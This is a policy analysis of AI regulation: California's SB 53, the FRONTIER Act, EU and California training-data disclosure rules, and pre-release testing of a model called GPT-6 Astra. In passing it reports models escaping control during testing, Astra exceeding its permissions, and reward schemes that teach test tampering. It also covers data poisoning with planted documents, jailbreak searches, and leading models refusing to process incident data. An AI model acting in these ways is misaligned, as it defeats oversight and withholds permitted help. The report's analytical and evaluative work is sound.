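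These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds evidence of a stolen model must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Extending the special protections to all staff and contractors would place very little burden on honest companies.

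### Penalties and the first big lawsuit

A large frontier developer that breaks SB 53 can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. C, with $20 billion in annual revenue, earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If C has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is at most $250,000 per violation, while a week's lead over a competitor could be worth hundreds of millions. The penalty may still be enough to keep a company from forgetting a report, since publishing one costs little and a public finding that it broke the law would be embarrassing, but it won't deter a company that has a strong commercial reason to hide something.

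SB 53's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

Other laws handle these problems differently. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would apply its penalty of up to $1 million to all frontier developers and treat each day as a separate violation, so a report that was 30 days late could cost $30 million. The EU sets its maximum at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, so C could owe $600 million. That maximum also rises as a company grows, unlike a fixed sum written into a statute in 2025.

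Enforcement in Europe has so far consisted mostly of requests for information, including the AI Office's letters about missing training summaries. California's most prominent case against a frontier developer relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

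The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its conduct was a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the company's published reports and strengthened safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

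The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, although courts can count violations in other ways. Bonta is also seeking two orders that could hurt OpenAI much more, one requiring it to change its practices and the other requiring it to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for either order.

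A frontier statute doesn't need to anticipate every failure if a state also has broad laws against deception and public harm. But those laws work slowly and after the event, and a company can't easily tell in advance what they require. A specific duty to test in a secure environment, with an inspector to check it, might have prevented the attack. The statute can also help a later lawsuit, because it requires companies to make public statements about safety, which a prosecutor can compare with what they did.

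### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released in June and then split into 11 bills to suit House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a secondary referral to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote on a combined package in December.

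On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill, but by 29 November there was still no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The present Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but President Trump could veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models and considerable doubt about their scope and timing.

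Most of the argument is about preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. The June draft would have suspended for three years state laws on how companies build models, including AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. The July bill is narrower in scope but has no end date. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting.

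The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. But the clause doesn't name them, and California could argue that obligations already in force are not "new". A drafter who wants to displace particular statutes would avoid some litigation by listing them.

Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling one model across the country needs one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on 1 December that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of states with difficult rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It also estimates that preemption would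 improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions.

The case for uniformity is strongest where rules contradict each other. Schruers gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. But the July bill would leave states free to pass laws protecting minors, including age verification rules, so it wouldn't solve that problem. The frontier laws mostly differ in strictness. A company that has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. It still has to pay lawyers to track the differences, but a company large enough to train a frontier model can afford them.

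Opponents fear that Congress will stop the states from acting and then do little itself. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", an objection that applies more strongly to the July bill. Fiefia had proposed a law much like California's. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the leader of the state senate, and the bill failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

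The two camps are closer on frontier safety than on AI in general. Fiefia wants the states to keep authority over child safety, deepfakes and fraud but accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, would like Congress to match the strongest state protections. California itself chose a single rule within the state, with SB 53 overriding any city or county law adopted since 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

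People still disagree about whether the national rule would be good enough to justify overriding state law. The July bill requires faster reports than SB 53, defines incidents more broadly, makes audits compulsory and sets much larger penalties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it omits the section on whistleblowers that was in the June draft. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas. So would general laws that don't target AI developers, such as those behind California's suit against OpenAI. In the short run, then, most Americans would get more protection from the bill than from their own state's law. The danger would come later, if the technology changed and Congress didn't respond, because the states would be unable to act in its place.

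The administration has also tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports Butler's reply that neither the president nor the commission has that power. Pressure may work even if Butler is right. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

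Trahan's November summary proposes a compromise called floor preemption. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. This removes the risk that Congress freezes the rules at today's level, but it gives up much of the uniformity that industry wants, because companies would still have to comply with the strictest state's law.

If the stronger of a federal and a state law is to apply, someone has to decide which is stronger. Suppose the federal law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours but does not cover near misses, while the state law allows ten days but covers both. The state law is weaker on timing and stronger on coverage. Congress could let a court compare the laws as a whole, or tell it to compare them duty by duty. Under the second method, a company would owe the federal incident report in 72 hours and the state near-miss report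 in ten days. That method is easier to apply, and a bill could adopt it in one sentence.

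## Disclosing training data

The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require developers to publish a description of the data they used to train their models. Companies publish little of this voluntarily. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose, and the 13 companies in its December 2025 edition averaged about 40 out of 100. The average was 58 in 2024, but the questions and the companies scored had changed since then. Training data remained among the most opaque subjects, as Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*.

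The two laws mostly help people such as a photographer who wants to know whether a company copied her pictures. They are less useful to someone judging whether a model could help a terrorist, who wants to know whether it was trained on papers about dangerous viruses.

### Preparing a disclosure

Staff who start on a disclosure the week before release will find much of the information gone, because by then they have merged, filtered and reshuffled the data many times. The work goes better in this order:

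1. List every source as it arrives, for pre-training and post-training alike. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* suggests sorting data by how the developer got it (from the public web, under licence, from paid workers, from users) and by what the developer used it for.
2. Record where each source came from, when, and on what terms.
3. Decide how much detail to publish about each source, and keep the full record.
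4. Publish the disclosure with the model.
5. Update it when further training changes the answers.

Take an invented company, Larkfield, that is about to release a text-only model called Heron. Its inventory might look like this:

| Source | Stage | Tokens after filtering | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public snapshot of the web | Pre-training | 5.4 trillion | Free to download, mixed copyright |
| Public collection of code | Pre-training | 450 billion | Open-source licences |
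| Encyclopedia and smaller public datasets | Pre-training | 150 billion | Open licences |
| Larkfield's own crawler, 2 million domains | Pre-training | 5 trillion | Mixed; excludes sites that opted out |
| News archives and books | Pre-training | 500 billion | Licensed from publishers |
| Business documents from a data broker | Pre-training | 200 billion | Contract with the broker |
| Conversations with Larkfield's chatbot | Post-training | 300 billion | Terms of service |
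| Text generated by other models | Both | 2 trillion | Terms set by each model's developer |

The total is 14 trillion tokens. The public will see much less than this table.

### The EU template, field by field

The AI Act obliges developers to use a form that the AI Office wrote. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides it into general information, a list of sources, and a short part on how the developer processed the data. Larkfield could fill it in as follows:

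| Field | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 1, 4 December 2026 |
| 1.1 Provider | Larkfield Inc., Toronto, with contact details; an authorised representative in Dublin |
| 1.2 Model | Heron 1.0; not based on another model; on the EU market from 4 December 2026 |
| 1.3 Type and size of data | Text, more than 10 trillion tokens; web pages, news, books, code and conversations; collected up to September 2026; mostly English, with all official EU languages present |
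| 2.1 Public datasets | Names of the web snapshot and the code collection, with links; a general description of the rest |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Licensed by rightsholders: yes, text. From other third parties: yes, business documents, some containing personal data |
| 2.3 Crawled data | The crawler's name and purpose; how it treats paywalls and opt-outs; January 2024 to September 2026; the kinds of site it visited; a downloadable list of domains |
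| 2.4 User data | From conversations with Larkfield's models: yes, text. From its other products: no |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that generated text; a description of one internal Larkfield model |
| 2.6 Other sources | Answers and ratings written by paid workers |
| 3.1 Copyright opt-outs | Signed the Code of Practice; the crawler checks each site's instructions before collecting |
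| 3.2 Illegal content | Keyword lists and a classifier to remove terrorist material |

Two entries need a calculation. A developer must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type. Heron's public datasets total 6 trillion tokens, so the threshold is 180 billion tokens. The web snapshot and the code collection exceed it, but the encyclopedia doesn't.

For crawled data, the developer must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. For Heron, that is 200,000 domains. A small or medium-sized company lists 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up with the same crawl would list 1,000.

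The form requires the least detail about licensed data. Larkfield spent heavily on half a trillion tokens from publishers, but it only has to tick "yes" and "text". The Commission reasons that those publishers already know about the licensing because they signed the contracts. A novelist whose publisher sold the rights may not know, and she can't find out from the form.

The developer must publish the summary on its website, and wherever else it distributes the model, by the day the model enters the EU market. If Larkfield keeps training Heron on new data that changes the answers in the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model, and so becomes the provider of the result, has to describe only the data it added. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish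 a summary, and they may leave gaps if they explain why they can't recover the information.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its disclosures about types and quantities of data apply to the model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission lets one summary cover several versions only if their separate summaries would have the same content. OpenAI is therefore predicting that its future training will not change these disclosures, and it will have to revise the document if it is wrong.

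### What the size bands hide

The form offers three size ranges for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Here are four invented models, each with 400 billion parameters. The last column uses the formula from the previous section, assuming one pass through the training data.

| Tokens | Band | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Middle | 3.6 × 10^21 |
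| 9.5 trillion | Middle | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 12 trillion | Top | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| 50 trillion | Top | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The two models in the middle band differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The models trained on 12 and 50 trillion tokens also share a band, although the second is over California's threshold for a frontier model and the first is well under it.

Many models already fall in the top band. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 there, along with SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

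The form also leaves out proportions. A trillion tokens of users' conversations would be 8% of the training data for a 12-trillion-token model and 2% for a 50-trillion-token model. Both developers would tick "yes", as would a developer that used only a thousand conversations.

The Commission could easily fix the size problem by requiring every developer to give the total to one significant figure. The form already lets developers state an approximate figure instead of ticking a band. The rule would distinguish 10 trillion from 50 trillion without revealing anything about the mix of data.

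### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade public summaries of the content used to train general-purpose AI models. Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and the third at Mozilla. They presented the paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

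They broke the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives contact details and whether these lead to someone who deals with the subject. An evaluator scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25. If a section had two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a developer that answered only the minor one would get 1 point out of 26, or 4%. A second person then checks the scores. The results go into a transparency grade, which measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which measures whether people can find it, understand it and act on it.

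In January 2026, reviewers found five documents to grade, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The document for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency. A "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33%. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft had answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

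Companies published many more summaries once enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by early August, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80. The lab has graded 64 of them. It also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none, though it calls that analysis preliminary.

| Provider | Graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
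|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+, A | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A, B+ | A+ | 0 |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+, B+ | 0 |
| SpeakLeash (Poland) | 1 | B+ | C+ | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C (one C+) | D+ | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

A D+ means a score between 40% and 49%, which Blankvoort and colleagues' *Methodology* (2026) labels "inadequate". Mistral's results suggest that developers don't earn high grades for being European or for publishing weights. The highest-graded developers are mostly small projects that build on public data and want others to be able to inspect it.

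Part of the gap comes from the scoring method. Developers can't lose points on a section about a source they didn't use. SmolLM3, Apertus and Bielik (SpeakLeash's model) each got 100% for transparency about user data because their developers answered that they had used none. Bria, an image company, got a B+ and an A. It says it trained only on licensed data, and the form has very few questions about such data. The graders also counted optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade doesn't prove a legal breach. They assumed that what a company wrote was true unless the document contradicted itself.

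According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but not which of its dated versions, so site owners couldn't check whether their pages were in the version used. Mistral didn't name its crawler, so publishers couldn't identify and block it. Some of the summaries were so well hidden that the lab found them by accident.

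Orr argues that even complete summaries would disappoint, because they list what is in a dataset without explaining why the developer put it there. Crawlers, for example, tend to favour older, well-linked, English-language sites, and nobody outside the companies knows how they set those priorities. This is a fair criticism for anyone studying bias, but it matters less to the photographer, who can use a list of domains without knowing why they were chosen.

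### AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to disclose a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, and whether some of it is synthetic, but the law doesn't prescribe a format. In its statement, OpenAI says it used publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. According to Orr, the statement doesn't explicitly identify whose copyrighted work is included.

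*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. A summary of the training data might name a dataset and its collection dates, but she would have to look for the drawing herself.

xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its choice of datasets was valuable because nobody else knew it. Its constitutional claims were that the law takes its property in breach of the Fifth Amendment and forces it to speak in breach of the First. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that it also relied on the Fourteenth.

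In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Mondaq points out that this is different from finding the law constitutional. xAI appealed. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the three judges seemed sceptical of the company at the hearing on 18 November and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The judges had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

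xAI's position is awkward for another reason. The AI Accountability Lab has graded EU summaries for two of its models, so the company has already published in Europe much the same sort of information that it says it can't safely publish in California. The two laws don't ask for exactly the same things, and a company may comply with one while fighting the other. Still, it is hard to see what secret a high-level summary would destroy that the European form left intact.

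### The AI Office's requests

The AI Office's formal requests to companies without training data summaries became public on 26 August 2026, when the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described them to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked how these companies comply with copyright rules, and separately asked some leading developers about security. The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), but the Commission hasn't named them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and then fine it for failing to answer.

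In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, as Arab 48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law.

The AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but not whether the developer used a particular book or photograph, so even strict enforcement won't settle copyright disputes. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that rightsholders must still prove in national courts that a company used their work. The summary gives them a starting point for finding that proof, and the missing domain lists matter more for this than anything else in the form.

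### Hazardous material

Even a correctly completed EU summary could leave out most of what a safety reviewer needs. The field on illegal content (3.2) comes closest to covering hazardous material. But a published paper on how a virus spreads is legal, and according to the template, the field doesn't cover a developer's other choices about data selection. Heron's summary would be the same whether Larkfield had removed every paper on dangerous viruses or none of them.

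In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their filter first searched each document for suspicious terms. Documents with enough of these terms went to a classifier, a small model that identified which ones were hazardous. Because most documents never reached the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

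The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attacker who downloads the weights and tries to restore the knowledge, the researchers trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that relied on existing safeguards added after pre-training. However, they could still use dangerous information if it was supplied in a prompt, as it might be by a search tool.

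Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then tested the model on multiple-choice questions where a guess is right 25% of the time. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. This removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which was small to begin with.

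Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering on medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Removing individual words and phrases from the training data suppressed medical knowledge as much as removing whole documents, and did less damage to neighbouring subjects. The effect grew with the size of the model. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation.

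All these models were far smaller than frontier models, which may be better at inferring the missing information from the data that remains. The evidence still justifies asking about filtering, especially when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because it can't add safeguards to other people's copies later. A useful disclosure would cover which subjects the developer filtered, whether it also filtered synthetic and post-training data, how much the filter missed in a sample, and how the filtered model performed on tests of dangerous knowledge. This information would also help biologists who want to use the model for vaccine research.

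### Leaked test questions

Many tests for AI models are on the internet, where developers collect training text. Suppose a model would get 60% on a 200-question test it had never seen, but its training data included 50 of the questions and their answers. If it remembers those 50 and gets 60% of the other 150, it scores 140 out of 200, or 70%.

Researchers at Scale AI measured the effect of test questions leaking into training data in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote roughly a thousand new problems in the style of a popular arithmetic test that had been online for years. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Most of the leading models scored about the same on both, so leakage doesn't explain their scores.

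Leakage skews different tests in different directions. Memorized answers make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge. In a test of conduct, a model that was trained on the scenario may have learned what the testers hope to see, which would make it look safer than it is. This second error is worse because it could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

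Developers can search their training data for test questions and report the overlap, or write new tests after training. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to make clear which alignment tests its staff had constructed after training. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also built ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, to answer the objection that a model might have seen the flaws in training. The EU template has no field for overlap searches or tests written after training.

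### Other models' text, and what post-training rewarded

The template does better on synthetic data, because it requires developers to name the models on the market that generated it. This matters for safety because a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's behavior, including when it refuses and what it gets wrong.

Where the EU's rules don't apply, developers seldom disclose training data in a standard form. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, but the cards rarely explained in any standard way which other models had shaped the one described. A company that builds on such a model can't tell whether the model's safety behaviour came from the developer's own work or from an unknown earlier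 model.

The form covers post-training data but not what the developer rewarded. Larkfield must disclose that paid workers wrote and rated answers, but not what it told them to prefer. It also needn't disclose that it rewarded Heron for code that passed automatic tests, which can teach a model to tamper with the tests. A reviewer would want a list of the tasks, who or what graded them, and any cheating that staff noticed. Of the details the form omits, these are probably the most useful for predicting how a model will behave, and the ones companies would fight hardest to keep secret.

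### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies object to disclosure mainly because of trade secrets, an objection that is stronger for some facts than for others. A rival that learned Heron's exact mix of sources, its filters and its reward scheme could save months of experiments, but it would gain very little from learning that Larkfield used a public web archive. The EU form already reflects this difference by leaving out the mix. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, accepts that some secrets are legitimate but argues that companies shouldn't use them as a blanket excuse to withhold information that people have good reasons to want.

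Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The comparison is too generous, because a food label lists ingredients in order of weight and neither California nor the EU requires even that for training data. But their best example shows why naming datasets is worthwhile. Outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in the dataset behind an early image generator, which was possible only because they could inspect it.

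Companies may also be vague because a list of sources can become evidence in a copyright suit. Orr observes that such suits have encouraged companies to say less about their data. This motive is understandable, but it is a poor reason for a legislature to allow secrecy, since one of the law's purposes is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

Security is a better argument for withholding details. A published list of the terms and papers that a filter removed would show someone planning an attack what to read. Detailed plans for future crawling could also help people who want to tamper with a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in 2025 that about 250 planted documents could create a hidden flaw in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Neither problem arises if a company publishes the subjects it filtered or the domains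 it has already crawled.

Cost is the weakest objection a large company can make to disclosing its training data. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration in Poland, produced a summary that scored 88% for transparency. The main expense is reconstructing records that a company never kept, which is a reason to give old models more time, as the EU does.

### Publishing or telling a regulator

Developers could disclose much of the information needed for safety confidentially, to a regulator or an outside reviewer. The AI Act already requires them to give the AI Office, on request, technical documentation that includes how they obtained, selected and filtered their data. This documentation covers far more than the public summary. An official can also ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with internal records, whereas nobody audits the public forms.

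Confidential disclosure has its own weaknesses. It doesn't help a photographer who doesn't know she has a claim. It works only if officials have the time and skill to read what they receive, and then act on it. It also withholds the information from outside researchers, who found the abuse material in the image dataset.

It therefore makes sense to disclose each fact to the people who can use it. Dataset names, crawler names, domains, dates and the use of personal data should be public, because the people with rights in the data are scattered and nobody else will act for them. A statute should require these disclosures, since each developer gains by staying vague and the surge of summaries around August 2026 suggests that companies respond to a legal deadline.

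For safety purposes, the public needs only short statements of which hazardous subjects the developer filtered from the training data, whether it checked that data for leaked test material, and which other models its model learned from. The developer can give the data mix, the filter's contents and the reward scheme to a regulator or reviewer. Researchers are still working out how to measure what a filter misses or how much of a test has leaked, so for now they should write and revise the format for the public statements. The law should require developers to keep the supporting records and produce them on request.

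## Testing a model before release

Training data gives only indirect evidence of what a model can do, so developers also test the model itself. The results should help them decide whether to release it, add safeguards or hold it back. INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation, advises testers with limited time or money to first work out which results would change what they do next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

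OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a long system card that covers the company's own tests and those of several outside organisations. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level the company calls Critical for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### From a threat to a score

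An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. OpenAI distinguishes novices who want to make a known pathogen from experts who want to design a new one. Its cybersecurity scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international finance. It also considers attacks that the model starts without a user's request. These attacks need separate tests, because checking users' identities does not stop a model that acts on its own.

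The testers then choose substitutes for the harmful task, since they can't let a novice try to make a pathogen. OpenAI thinks novices get stuck mainly in the laboratory, where they need practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing. It therefore asks the model to work out what went wrong in biology experiments and compares the model's scores with specialists' scores.

Testers should also decide in advance which score will trigger action. Otherwise a company with a launch date can look at a worrying result and conclude that the test was too easy. OpenAI uses four tests for the threat from novices:

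| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score that the top fifth of specialists reached. On the test of hands-on knowledge, it is the score that the specialists' most common answers would get. Astra exceeded three thresholds when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, so the company kept its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution. It says laboratory studies could still change its conclusion.

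Astra fell short of the thresholds on all four tests for the threat from experts. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The card doesn't give the date OpenAI chose any of its thresholds, so a reader can't check that they came before the results. It also doesn't specify a score that would have stopped the release.

A test finds only the abilities that testers manage to draw out, a process they call elicitation. They give the model suitable tools, several attempts and plenty of time, and where possible they use a version that doesn't refuse. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker needs only one success. A model with a 10% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

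The length of a test can matter just as much. OpenAI told Astra to break into a widely used browser, let it run up to 64 subordinate agents, and forbade the supervising experts to give it ideas. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Testers who stopped after a day would have reported that it had failed. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because someone with better prompts or more time might get more out of the model.

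Safeguards need their own tests. SecureBio, a biology nonprofit, tested Astra with its safeguards on by sending it a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It still answered about one in six, though these answers may vary a lot in how dangerous they are. It also allowed fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

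A model that refuses too many requests can do harm. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its servers, leading US models refused to process the data, so the company used a Chinese model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

OpenAI also hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The organisations could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, but still found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some that got the model to help with attacks on software, and the company added defences against them.

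The last step is to report the methods and the uncertainty. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the country's AI Safety Institute asks testers to state the purpose of a test, how they ran it and which settings they used. Testers should withhold working jailbreaks and questions about making weapons, but can describe how they wrote and checked those questions.

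The institute also wants almost every result to include a confidence interval, the range of scores that a similar set of questions might produce. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. OpenAI reports that in one test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 software barriers and GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. The same calculation gives intervals of about 27% to 65% for Astra and 1% to 22% for Sol. Astra is very probably better at this, but 22 barriers are too few to show by how much.

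OpenAI's card is fairly candid about failures. It includes dated corrections and examples of Astra exceeding its permissions. It omits the detailed biological scenarios and a fuller internal report on safeguards, partly for good security reasons. But there was no security reason to omit how long most outside testers had. The card reports that Apollo Research had three days but omits that SecureBio had four.

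### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a model never misbehaves in 300 trials. Its failure rate could be zero, or just low enough for 300 trials to miss. If the model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

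If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1,000 |

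Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Even then, a popular model could still fail 1,000 times in 10 million uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of failure, since 1,000 wrong dates would matter much less than 1,000 deleted databases.

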